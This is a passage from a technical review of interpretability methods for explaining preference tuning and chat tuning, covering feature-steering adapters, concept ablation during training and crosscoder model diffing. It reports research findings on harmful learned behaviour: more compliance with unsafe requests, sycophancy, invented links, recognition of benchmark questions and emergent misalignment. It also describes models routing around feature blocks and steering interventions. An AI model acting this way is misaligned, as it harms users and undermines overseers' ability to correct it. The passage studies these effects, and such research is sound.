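Here π is the model's probability for a response, |y| is the response's length in tokens, and σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The loss falls as the preferred response's average log-probability per token rises relative to the rejected one's. Ferrao and colleagues set β to 10 and γ to 5, so a model that scored both responses equally would have a loss of ln(1 + e⁵), or 5.01. Before preference tuning, the loss was higher, at 6.99 for the 2B model and 6.09 for the 9B model. A further penalty on the size of v keeps the adapter sparse. After training, the adapter steered an average of 95 features per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model. SimPO has no KL penalty, so nothing in the loss directly keeps the model close to where it started.

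The pairs came from a version of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, in which an automated reward model had scored the responses. Any pressure towards style therefore came from that model's scores, which may not match what people prefer.

### Did style features do the work?

Ferrao and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek V3, read the label of every feature and decide whether it was about alignment and whether it was about style. They then compared each category's share of the active features with its share in the unmodified model:

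| Model and category | Share before | Relative change | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, alignment | 22.8% | −44% | 12.9% |
| 2B, style | 19.4% | +155% | 49.5% |
| 9B, alignment | 19.2% | −54% | 8.8% |
| 9B, style | 11.7% | +256% | 41.7% |

They take this as a sign that the adapter suppresses alignment concepts and amplifies style. The fall in alignment's share is less informative than it looks, because shares have to add up to 100%. At 9B, the total share of non-style features fell from 88.3% to 58.3%, a drop of 34%, so alignment features would have lost about a third of their share even if the adapter had treated them like the rest of that group. At 2B, the same calculation gives a drop of 37%, compared with the reported 44%. The shares also count features regardless of their strength, so they can't show that any honesty feature became weaker.

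The ablations are better evidence. Ferrao and colleagues set the adapter's output to zero for one category at a time and measured the loss again. This undoes exactly the change that training made to those features, so it avoids the problem of arbitrary steering strengths. The last row is the model with no adapter at all:

| Adapter output removed | Loss, 2B | Loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
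| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All | 6.99 | 6.09 |

In the 2B model, the adapter lowered the loss by 4.41. Removing the style features raises the loss by 2.54, or 58% of that reduction, while removing the alignment features raises it by 0.05, or 1%.

The results differ for the 9B model, where the total improvement is 3.63. Removing style features undoes 0.75 of it (21%), and removing alignment features undoes 0.21 (6%). Removing both undoes 1.64, well above the sum of 0.96. Removing the alignment features therefore undoes 0.21 if the style features are still present and 0.89 if they are not (4.10 − 3.21). Averaging over the two orders of removal gives 1.09 for style and 0.55 for alignment, a ratio of about two to one.

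Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of style and alignment are entangled. The two groups of features may also partly compensate for each other. The shape of the loss may contribute too, because it is nearly flat for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. A first ablation can reduce that margin with little effect on the loss, and a second then raises the loss more. Whatever the reason, more than half of the 9B improvement (1.99 of 3.63) remains when both categories are ablated, so most of what the 9B adapter learned is neither style nor alignment, as the classifier defines them.

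### Loss per feature

The headline comparison divides each increase in loss by the number of features in the category. At 2B this gives 2.54/15,391 for style and 0.05/11,143 for alignment, a ratio of 37. At 9B it gives 0.75/1,889 and 0.21/2,920, a ratio of 5.5. (The paper's own sensitivity analysis starts from 4.83 for the 9B ratio, which doesn't match these figures.)

The loss per alignment feature is misleading because it divides by all 2,920 alignment features, most of which have little effect. The 9B adapter steers about 58 features per token, and it steers a small group of features far more often than the rest. Adding a thousand alignment features that the adapter never steers would lower the loss per alignment feature without changing the model.

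We can make a rough correction using the published shares, if they describe the features that the adapter steers. At 9B, 41.7% of 58 is about 24 style features per token, and 8.8% is about 5 alignment features. The loss per feature in use is then 0.031 for style and 0.041 for alignment, so the advantage of style disappears. At 2B, the advantage shrinks from 37 times to about 13 times. A better test would compare the style features with random sets of features that the adapter steers equally often and equally strongly, but the paper's only benchmark assumes that loss should rise in proportion to the number of features removed.

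The categories are also uncertain. One author labelled 300 features per category for each model without seeing the classifier's answers. Agreement between the author and the classifier, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.45 for alignment at 2B to 0.76 for style at 2B. For style at 9B it was 0.46, and the classifier found only 23 of the 67 features that the author called style. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 78% for answering "not style" every time.

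Ferrao and colleagues tested whether such errors could explain their result, and found that style features still had at least 21 times the effect of alignment features at 2B and 3 times at 9B. But this analysis covers only features wrongly included in a category. The missed features matter more at 9B, because ablating "style" probably left most style features active. The total effect of style could then be much larger than 0.75, which would support the paper's thesis but make its 9B numbers hard to use.

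The alignment category is also much broader than honesty. The classifier's instructions list ten kinds of alignment feature, including power-seeking, social bias, refusals and complex planning. No experiment isolated honesty features, so the data support at most the claim that style outweighed this mixed group.

### How an adapter leaks

The adapter keeps each feature's direction but can change when the feature is active, because v depends on the whole activation, including the reconstruction residual. For example, it could raise a feature labelled "em dash" whenever the prompt is about medicine, which would make the label misleading.

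The adapter can also change the activation in ways that no label describes. An activation in these models has a few thousand numbers, and the 2B dictionary has about 65,000 directions, so many different combinations of features produce nearly the same change. Suppose "comma" points along (1, 0.2) and "dash" along (1, −0.2), and both are strongly active. Raising the first by 5 and lowering the second by 5 changes the activation by (0, 2). The large component that the two features share, which we might call punctuation, cancels out, and the remaining change is along an axis that neither label describes. A list of the feature changes would still show two large adjustments to punctuation.

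Nothing in the training discourages this. A jointly trained concept bottleneck model has a concept loss with some weight λ, which is effectively zero here. The sparsity penalty limits how much the adapter changes the features, regardless of the purpose of the changes.

The sample outputs suggest that the feature labels did not describe what the adapter was doing. Ferrao and colleagues print the 2B model's answers to questions about Broadway actors, the names of US states and the music of the 1920s. In all three, the most strongly steered feature is labelled as being about legal proceedings, followed by features for the start of a document and for mathematical notation. They interpret this as a formatting mask that the adapter applies regardless of topic. That may be right, but it is a new interpretation based on the outputs, and no one would have reached it from the label "legal proceedings".

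Explaining the adapter's effect requires knowing the contexts in which it changes features, as well as the features' labels. For comparison, Ferrao and colleagues took the average difference in feature activations between preferred and rejected responses and added it as a fixed vector at every token. At the best strength, this lowered the 2B model's loss only to 5.39, while the adapter lowered it to 2.58. A table of average activation shifts would therefore have captured about a third of the improvement.

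### Is the adapter a proxy for ordinary tuning?

Ferrao and colleagues describe FSRL as a "transparent proxy for observing the alignment process". To check it, they compared the adapted models with models whose weights had all been trained with SimPO. For 2B they trained this model themselves, and for 9B they used the checkpoint published by SimPO's creators. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, MMLU tests general knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods:

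| Model | Loss | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, untuned | 6.99 | 53.45 | 30.11 | 55.77 |
| 2B, full SimPO | 2.19 | 4.40 | 50.28 | 61.35 |
| 2B, adapter | 2.58 | 7.05 | 41.95 | 56.10 |
| 9B, untuned | 6.09 | 75.73 | 33.86 | 61.02 |
| 9B, full SimPO | 2.74 | 77.78 | 58.24 | 59.40 |
| 9B, adapter | 2.46 | 0.00 | 43.69 | 62.08 |

Judged only by preference loss, the adapter works well, and at 9B it beats full SimPO. But the 9B adapter solves none of the mathematics problems, while full SimPO slightly improves on the untuned model. The adapted model's writing also gets much worse. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, the untuned 9B model wins 34.71% of comparisons and the adapted one wins 0.20%. The paper gives no AlpacaEval result for full SimPO, so the adapter can't be compared with ordinary tuning on this test. The adapted 2B model's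 answers illustrate this kind of damage, with words run together, stray bold markers and characters from other scripts. Ferrao and colleagues think the adapter pushes style features to extreme values because there is no KL penalty to limit this.

At 2B, the two methods do agree on mathematics, as both nearly eliminate the model's ability to do it. This modestly supports the proxy, though two models can fail the same test for different reasons.

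Similar loss doesn't guarantee a similar mechanism, even between two adapters. An earlier 2B version used a different dictionary and allowed negative feature activations. Its preference loss was 2.60, almost the same as the final version's 2.58, but it steered 360 features per token instead of 95 and scored 44.05 on GSM8K instead of 7.05. Because adapters this different can have nearly the same loss, the loss can't establish that either works like full fine-tuning.

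Retraining gives another reason for caution. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not use the style features, the 9B loss still fell to 2.62, which is 96% of the original improvement. Removing the same features after training had undone 21% of it. The first adapter used style features, but they were hardly necessary for lowering the preference loss at this scale. Some of the features that replaced them were probably style features that the classifier had missed. At 2B, the new adapter only reached a loss of 3.90, so style features were harder to replace there. Win rates recovered a little, to 5.57% at 9B and 2.93% at 2B, compared with 8.48% for the untuned 2B model.

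The paper also gives a theoretical argument relating the adapter to LoRA, a common, compute-efficient form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank matrix to a model's weights. Near any given activation, the adapter's correction has the same effect as a LoRA update to the next weight matrix, with rank at most the number of steered features. But the equivalent update varies from token to token, whereas LoRA learns one for all inputs, and the proof omits the residual connections around each layer. More importantly, the proof concerns which changes an adapter can express, and training might still find a different solution when it can alter every layer.

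Ferrao and colleagues reasonably reply that they built FSRL as a diagnostic tool and never meant it to compete with full fine-tuning. A fixed dictionary avoids the question of whether features keep their meaning in a changed model. Once someone has trained and labeled the dictionary, others can reuse it with any differentiable training objective and can switch off any part of the learned policy. They accept that a fixed dictionary rules out discovering new features, and they list a comparison with ordinary model diffing as future work. FSRL works as a way to find which features a preference loss can exploit, and it raises a useful suspicion about formatting. But until someone makes that comparison, it doesn't show which features ordinary SimPO changes.

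*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) also studied preference data, but found more features for discourse than for structure. It used the same two Gemma sizes as FSRL, with another version of UltraFeedback, later layers and different dictionaries. In the 9B model, the researchers ranked features by how much more often each was active in preferred than in rejected responses, then had GPT-5-mini categorize the top and bottom 50. Of these 100 features, 62 concerned discourse, which covers ways of managing a conversation such as hedges, clarifications and polite openings. Only 6 concerned structure, such as lists and layout, the same number as in a random sample of 50. The researchers note the contrast with FSRL. Some of it may come from how the features were classified, since the FSRL classifier counts markers of formal or informal tone as formatting, and no human checked GPT-5-mini's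 categories.

Direct evidence on ordinary SimPO is thin. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied it with LoRA to three models of 3 to 4 billion weights and found that it largely preserved the geometry of their activations, while the effects of tuning methods in general differed between model families. That sounds unlike an adapter that wrecks a model's prose. But none of the models was a Gemma, and the dictionaries were very small, with a stated 4,096 features trained on 200,000 tokens. (Two of the features discussed have numbers above 4,096, so even the stated size may be wrong.)

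### Predicting what training will teach

We can also test an explanation of fine-tuning by using it to predict the result of an ordinary training run, or by removing the supposed cause from the run. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did both in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They mainly used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open preference dataset. They tuned with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which resembles SimPO but measures each response's probability relative to its probability under the model before tuning.

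Before any preference tuning, they ran a dictionary over the responses in the dataset, grouped features that tend to be active together, and sorted the response pairs by topic. For each topic, they measured how much more often a group of features appeared in preferred responses than in rejected ones, then subtracted the same difference for the rest of the data. Suppose a group is active in 60% of preferred responses and 35% of rejected ones on religious topics, a difference of 25 points, and the difference elsewhere is 5 points. The score is 20 points, which predicts that training will make those features more common on religious topics.

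They then trained the model with DPO, had it answer prompts from the dataset before and after training, and compared the predicted changes with the observed ones. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicted how responses to particular kinds of prompt would change, explained 58%. Many of its prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

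The R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it links the training data to the model's outputs without identifying what changed inside the model. The same dictionary was used to read both the training responses and the model's new responses, and text full of bold type will activate a feature for bold type whatever mechanism produced it.

The features pointed to examples in Dolci where the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, which suggested that the model would refuse fewer harmful requests after DPO than before it. Separate safety benchmarks, which don't use the feature dictionary, confirmed this prediction.

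To test for causation, Bhalla and colleagues altered the training in four ways. Data filtering removes the examples or tokens in which a concept explains the preference. Reward shaping subtracts a score s for the concept from the reward, so that r becomes r − λs. Activation steering adds the concept's direction during training, so that the weights need to change less to express it. Inoculation prompting does the same with an instruction that is present during training and absent at test time.

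They first tried the four methods on traits they had planted by rewriting the responses to 5% of prompts. One was a habit of mentioning goblins, which then appeared in half of the responses on a standard set of tasks. All four methods reduced the planted traits substantially, but filtering individual tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness.

The formatting experiment bears directly on Ferrao and colleagues' claim. DPO on Dolci made the model use more bold type, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables, all of which a simple text search can count. So ordinary preference tuning does teach formatting, at least with this model and dataset. Token filtering and reward shaping brought the rates back towards their pre-DPO levels with little loss of general ability.

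However, interventions aimed at one attribute usually reduced the others too, so a method targeting bold type was often acting on style in general. Dictionary features were more selective than other tools but less effective, perhaps because the dictionary splits bold type into several narrower features and the intervention affected only some of them. A successful intervention on "bold" is therefore weak evidence that the model learned bold type separately from other aspects of style.

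Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Steering the preferred responses towards refusal worked poorly and weakened the direction used for steering, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to the model learning to bypass the intervention.

Most of the narrower behaviours were hard to reduce. The prompt-specific predictions were flattery in answers about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions and invented links to sensitive resources. DPO increased all four, and the best intervention reduced each on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically reliable. Removing the fan-fiction examples did not stop the model from learning that behaviour. General sycophancy was already high before DPO. Stronger reward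 shaping returned it to roughly that level but no lower, and very strong shaping damaged other abilities. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that their method works best when concepts are independent and well represented in the data.

### Blocking a feature during training

A more direct test of an internal explanation is to remove the supposed cause from the activations during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt and colleagues) does this for a chosen set of directions. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, each activation h at a given layer becomes h − UUᵀh. The projection applies in both the forward pass, which computes the output, and the backward pass, which computes the weight updates (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Inoculation Adapters*). Training then cannot lower the loss by using those directions at that layer.

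In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on narrow bad advice, which made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful. Blocking a small set of directions reduced this to 0.0%, while blocking a random set of the same size made no difference. Nadaf had extracted the directions beforehand by having the model read the same text as the words of a reckless speaker and of a careful one. However, blocking the extracted directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Riché and colleagues warn about this confound, since a learning rate of zero would also prevent every unwanted side effect.

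Their own comparison avoids it by training on data that combine a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as speaking French and giving harmful advice. Across nine such setups, concept ablation did worse on average than the best methods, though the uncertainty was large. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), blocking five directions at the middle layer reduced the traces of narrow training only modestly.

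A milder approach is to penalise particular features instead of deleting directions. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used steering to find features that could both cause and suppress harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned the model with an added penalty whenever one of those features moved beyond its base-model activation in the harmful direction. With a strong penalty, harmful answers on unrelated questions fell by 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%. This is good evidence that the features mattered, because the model still learned what it was trained to do.

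With longer training, though, the harmful answers returned despite the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence consistent with the model producing them through other features or layers, much as the 9B adapter reached almost the same loss when it could no longer use the listed style features. If a behaviour survives such a block, the original model may still have used the blocked features to produce it, because the model trained with the block may have learned it another way.

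## Chat tuning: features that looked new and were not

Chat tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. A change this broad makes it a natural place to look for features that training created. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once, can contain such features, while a dictionary fixed before training, like the one behind Ferrao and colleagues' adapter, cannot. The first crosscoders seemed to find thousands of features that existed in only one of the two models. When researchers repeated the experiment on an open model, about two thirds of the features that looked new were also present in the base model.

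### One dictionary for two models

Write h₀ for the base model's activation and h₁ for the chat model's activation, at the same layer and the same token. A crosscoder encodes the two together into one list z of feature activations, then decodes that list twice, with a separate direction for each model:

encoder: z = σ(E₀h₀ + E₁h₁ + a)

decoders: ĥ₀ = Σ zⱼpⱼ + b₀ and ĥ₁ = Σ zⱼqⱼ + b₁

loss: ‖h₀ − ĥ₀‖² + ‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + λ Σ zⱼ(‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖)

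Feature j has the direction pⱼ in the base model and qⱼ in the chat model. With e₀ and e₁ for the two reconstruction residuals, the change in the activation is

h₁ − h₀ = Σ zⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ) + (b₁ − b₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

With an ordinary dictionary, the directions stay fixed and the feature activations change. Here each feature has a single activation for both models, so any difference between the models has to appear in the directions. The most extreme case is a feature with no direction in one of the models.

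The relative norm measures how close a feature comes to this:

r = ½ (1 + (‖q‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖p‖, ‖q‖))

A feature with ‖q‖ = 1 and ‖p‖ = 0.1 has r = ½(1 + 0.9) = 0.95. Under the usual cut-offs, a feature counts as base-only if r is below 0.1, shared if r is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if r is above 0.9.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions, ‖p‖ + ‖q‖, rather than using the length of the single vector formed by joining them, √(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²). If ‖q‖ is 1, shrinking ‖p‖ from 0.1 to 0 lowers the sum by 0.1 but the square root by only 0.005. The sum therefore pushes short directions all the way to zero, which makes model-specific features easy to spot.

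In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced the method. They trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms fell into three obvious groups, with between four and five thousand features specific to each model. They took these to be features that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, but called the work preliminary and reported that they could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

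*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) found the same three groups in Google's Gemma 2 2B, using a much smaller dictionary of 16,384 features. About 225 features were specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model. The pattern was easy to reproduce, but the replication used the same penalty, so it could not rule out that the penalty produced the pattern.

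### How the penalty makes old features look new

A zero direction is supposed to mean that the base model lacks the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identified two ways the penalty can produce a zero for a feature the base model has.

They call the first Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept lies along the same direction in both models, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and let λ be 0.7. If the crosscoder reproduces an amount u of the concept in the base model, the part of the loss that depends on u is

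(0.3 − u)² + 0.7u

At u = 0 the slope is −0.6 + 0.7 = 0.1, so reproducing any of the concept raises the loss, and the best choice is u = 0. For the chat model the loss is (1 − v)² + 0.7v, which is smallest at v = 0.65. The base direction is therefore zero, the relative norm is 1, and the feature counts as chat-only, although the base model has the concept at almost a third of the chat model's strength. The missing 0.3 goes into the base model's reconstruction residual. The same happens to any component weaker than λ/2.

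The second fault, Latent Decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose that over 100 tokens the concept is active with strength 1 in both models on 60, in the chat model alone on 20, and in the base model alone on 20. The most informative dictionary would have three features for it: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. If all directions have length 1, the penalty (leaving out λ) is 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160. But a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each active on 80 tokens, can reproduce everything on their own with the same penalty, 80 + 80 = 160. The loss is the same, and the dictionary has room for one more feature. However, on 60 of the 80 tokens where the "chat-only" feature is active, the concept is also active in the base model.

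Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their own crosscoder, each with a chat-only and a base-only feature that had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9).

### Looking for the feature in the base model

To find out how common these faults were, Minder and colleagues devised a check called Latent Scaling. It takes a chat-only feature and asks how well its chat direction, multiplied by some factor β, would explain a set of target vectors y. The best factor minimises the squared error over many tokens:

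β = argmin Σ ‖βzq − y‖², which gives β = Σ z(q·y) / (‖q‖² Σ z²)

They compute β once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model, then divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the base model has nothing corresponding to the feature, and a ratio near 1 means the feature is equally present in both models.

Each fault has its own ratio because the concept ends up in a different place in each case. For Complete Shrinkage, the targets are what remains of the activation after subtracting every other feature. In the example above, that leaves 0.3 of the concept in the base model and 1 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.3. For Latent Decoupling, the targets are the reconstructions ĥ₀ and ĥ₁. The chat-only feature is active on 80 tokens, and on 60 of them another feature puts the same concept into the base reconstruction, so the reconstruction ratio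 is 60/80, or 0.75. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so both of the invented features fail.

The proposed remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed number of active features per token, averaged over a batch. It keeps the features with the largest zⱼ(‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖) and sets all others to zero. Giving an active feature a base direction then adds no penalty, which removes the incentive to discard the 0.3. BatchTopK also discourages Latent Decoupling, which uses up more of the limited activations. In the example, the three-feature dictionary needs 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 activations and the two-feature one needs 160.

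Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 features and about 100 active per token. They then repeated the comparison on other pairs, including two chat models that developers had trained further on medical text and on reasoning. The table counts a feature as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

| What the tuned model was tuned for | Fine-tuned-only, with penalty | False | Fine-tuned-only, BatchTopK | False |
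|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (Gemma 2 2B) | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Chat (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Chat (Llama 3.2 1B) | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Medicine (Gemma 2 2B) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Reasoning (Qwen 1.5B) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The first three rows are strong evidence that the penalty caused the problem. The last two are harder to interpret because a method that finds no features can't produce false ones. Narrow training may have created no features, or the crosscoder may have missed them.

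BatchTopK also does better when both methods select the same number of features, so its advantage isn't only that it selects fewer. Among the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms in each Gemma crosscoder, 979 had both ratios below 0.4 in the BatchTopK crosscoder, compared with 201 in the other.

### Patching chat features into base activations

The evidence so far concerns where features are present. To test whether those features account for the chat model's behaviour, Minder and colleagues built hybrid activations. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, swapped in the chat version of a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the unmodified chat model's on 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model.

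With no features patched in, the divergence is at its highest, and this is the baseline for the percentages that follow. It was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens measured as over whole answers, because the two models differ most in how they begin. (The researchers left out the very first token of each answer, for a reason connected with another of their experiments.)

Two of the hybrids separate the change in the features from the change in the residual. The first, ĥ₁ + e₀, combines all the chat model's dictionary features with the base model's residual. The second, ĥ₀ + e₁, combines the base model's features with the chat model's residual. If the features accounted for the whole change, the first would bring the divergence close to zero and the second would barely lower it.

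The dictionary lowered the divergence by 59% over full answers and by 78% over the first nine tokens, with almost identical figures for both kinds of crosscoder. The residual alone did slightly better than the dictionary over full answers, but more than twice as badly over the first nine tokens.

This is the study's most important result for anyone who wants to explain chat tuning by listing features. The patch used all 73,728 features at once, without selection, labels or thresholds, so its result is an upper limit on what any list drawn from this dictionary could achieve in the same test. Even so, what the dictionary left out accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour over a whole answer as what it contained. The features do much better on the opening words, which determine whether the model refuses, agrees or asks for more detail.

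The two reductions add up to more than 100%, so neither is a share of the mechanism. A fairer division averages each part's contribution over the order in which the two are added. If the residual's "slightly better" means 60%, the dictionary contributes 59% when added first and 40% when added second, so each part contributes about half on average.

The crosscoders did well by the usual standard, with the BatchTopK version explaining 87.6% of the variance in the two models' activations on held-out text. But the difference between two similar models' activations can be small compared with the activations themselves. An error of 12% hardly matters for describing one model, but it may be as large as the difference the dictionary is supposed to explain.

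The experiment also took all layers after the thirteenth from the chat model, so the hybrid already had the effect of chat tuning on half the network. It therefore tests whether the features supply what the chat model's later layers need, which is easier than turning a base model into a chat model. So even the 78% does not measure sufficiency in the sense defined earlier.

### Does the ranking find the features that matter?

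In practice, an explanation names a few features, usually those at the top of some ranking. Minder and colleagues therefore took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norm in the BatchTopK crosscoder and patched in the upper and lower halves separately. On the first nine tokens, the upper half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower half by 6%. In the crosscoder trained with the penalty, features with high relative norms did no better than those with lower ones, or did worse. Ranking its features by Latent Scaling instead made it nearly as effective as BatchTopK on the early tokens.

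The two crosscoders contained about the same information on chat behaviour, but an analyst who sorted the features in each by relative norm would have got a useful list from one and a misleading list from the other.

The 50% is impressive because those 1,588 features make up only about 2% of the dictionary, but it doesn't show that the new features produced the result. Only 134 features in this crosscoder qualify as chat-only, so the base model also has more than 90% of the patched features to some degree. The experiment never patched in the 134 alone.

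The contrast with the lower half may also be somewhat exaggerated. Features specific to one model tend to be active more often than shared ones, and more frequent activation usually means a larger effect, whatever the feature represents. A better control would match the two halves for frequency and strength. The paper also describes the patch inconsistently. The printed formula adds each feature's chat contribution to the base activation without removing the base model's own version, which would count the common part of a partly shared feature twice and put the lower half at a disadvantage. But the paper's description of the full replacement implies that the base version was removed.

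### What the surviving features respond to

The 134 chat-only features are much easier to interpret than the thousands they replaced. Some respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, requests that lack necessary information, or the answer length the user wants. Several respond to different kinds of refusal. For example, one is strongly active on a question about building a bomb but inactive on an insult to French people, and another shows the opposite pattern.

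Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with these two features on the question "How do I make cheese?" The first made it decline, saying that cheese-making is complex and needs safety precautions. The second, at five times the largest activation they had observed, made it warn against stereotypes. In both cases the model then gave some information about cheese. The features can clearly trigger different kinds of refusal, but steering at strengths like these gives little evidence of how much they contribute to ordinary refusals.

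About 40% of the chat-only features are mostly active on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers. This suggested another hybrid, with the chat model's complete activation at the markers and the base model's activation everywhere else. The divergence came down to 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, which matches or slightly beats the 1,588 top-ranked features. (At the first token of an answer this hybrid is nearly identical to the chat model, which is why the researchers excluded that token throughout.)

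A rule that uses positions and no concepts thus does as well as the best list of features. The two accounts are compatible, because much of what the features represent may be stored at the markers for use at later tokens. But Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's official markers because these often broke the base model, which suggests that its activations on them are abnormal. That could explain part of the difference at the markers, since replacing abnormal activations with normal ones would lower the divergence even if the replacement contained nothing specific about refusals or false statements. Minder and colleagues think that leaving out the official markers may also help explain why that earlier crosscoder found so few chat-specific features.

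### New features, or old ones at new times

The study covers the middle layers of small models and mostly leaves aside base-only and shared features. A more serious limit, which the paper acknowledges, is that a crosscoder cannot distinguish features that training created from existing features that have become active in different places.

This happens because both models share a single activation zⱼ for each feature. Suppose that the base model has a direction for refusal and uses it when a character in a story declines an invitation. Chat tuning leaves the direction unchanged, but the chat model uses it when a user asks for something dangerous instead. No single zⱼ can be right for both models on either kind of text, so the crosscoder needs two features, one with a direction only in the base model and one with a direction only in the chat model. The second has a relative norm of 1. It also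 passes Latent Scaling, because the base model does not use the refusal direction wherever this feature is active, so both ratios are 0. The feature would pass every test in the study for being chat-specific, but it would still be false to say that training created a refusal feature.

Something like this does occur. Of the 109 pairs with matching directions, about 60% were mainly active in different contexts, and some almost never overlapped. These pairs came from the crosscoder with the penalty, and BatchTopK produced none by the same measure. That is somewhat reassuring, but a search for near-identical directions would miss any feature reused along a slightly different direction.

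*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic update by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Their crosscoders kept finding almost equal numbers of features exclusive to the base and the fine-tuned model, often on similar subjects. This puzzled them, because if training mostly added abilities, the fine-tuned model would be expected to have more exclusive features. They reproduced the symmetry with artificial data in which the two models had the same features but did not always activate them together. Features that the models rarely activated together appeared as exclusive to each model, in equal numbers. They think this plausibly explains at least part of the symmetry, but leave open whether crosscoder features reflect differences in how the models compute or only more superficial differences in representation.

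### The bias towards shared features

Crosscoders are also prone to missing new features, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why. A shared feature is penalized for two directions, but it also reduces the error in two models, so when a feature's benefit exceeds its penalty, sharing it doubles the net benefit. When dictionary space is limited, an exclusive feature therefore has to be active very often to be included. In the Anthropic models they studied, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. In artificial data, the effect disappeared when the dictionary had far more places than there were true features.

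BatchTopK has the same bias. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, and so displaces a chat-only feature that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. They tried to remove the bias by choosing the active features separately for each model. This produced more features that appeared chat-only, but no more that genuinely were, and it increased Latent Decoupling. The bias is worst for narrow fine-tuning, where *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that shared features keep taking the few active slots. This may explain the medical and reasoning rows of the table.

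One remedy is to designate some features as permanently shared between the two models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this for about 10,000 of some 250,000 features and cut the penalty on those features to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal level. Most of the features exclusive to one model then became interpretable. In a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned assistant, the exclusive features concerned topics such as tool use and chatbot behaviour.

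Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further and divided the whole dictionary in advance. In their dedicated-feature crosscoder, some features belong only to model A, some only to model B, and the rest are shared. If A, B and S are the three sets of features, the error to be minimised is

‖h₀ − Σ zⱼpⱼ (j in A or S)‖² + ‖h₁ − Σ zⱼqⱼ (j in B or S)‖²

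Features in A have no direction in the second model, so training doesn't push them to become shared. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder. It also produced more false positives in most settings.

Real models have no list of true concepts to compare with, so Jiralerspong and Bricken tested exclusivity by transferring features between models. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to carry a feature's direction across, steered both models with the feature, and had a language model rate how similar the results were. A feature counted as exclusive if its effect did not carry over to the other model. More of the dedicated features than of the standard ones got the top exclusivity score.

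They consider the extra false positives a good tradeoff for safety auditing, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a harmless one. The tradeoff is less attractive for explaining fine-tuning. A missing base direction in a standard crosscoder is at least weak evidence that the base model lacks the feature, but the new design removes that direction deliberately, so a fixed share of the dictionary will be exclusive to one model even if training created no new features. The published tests also compare models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, which share far less than a base model and its chat version.

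### Reading one model at a time

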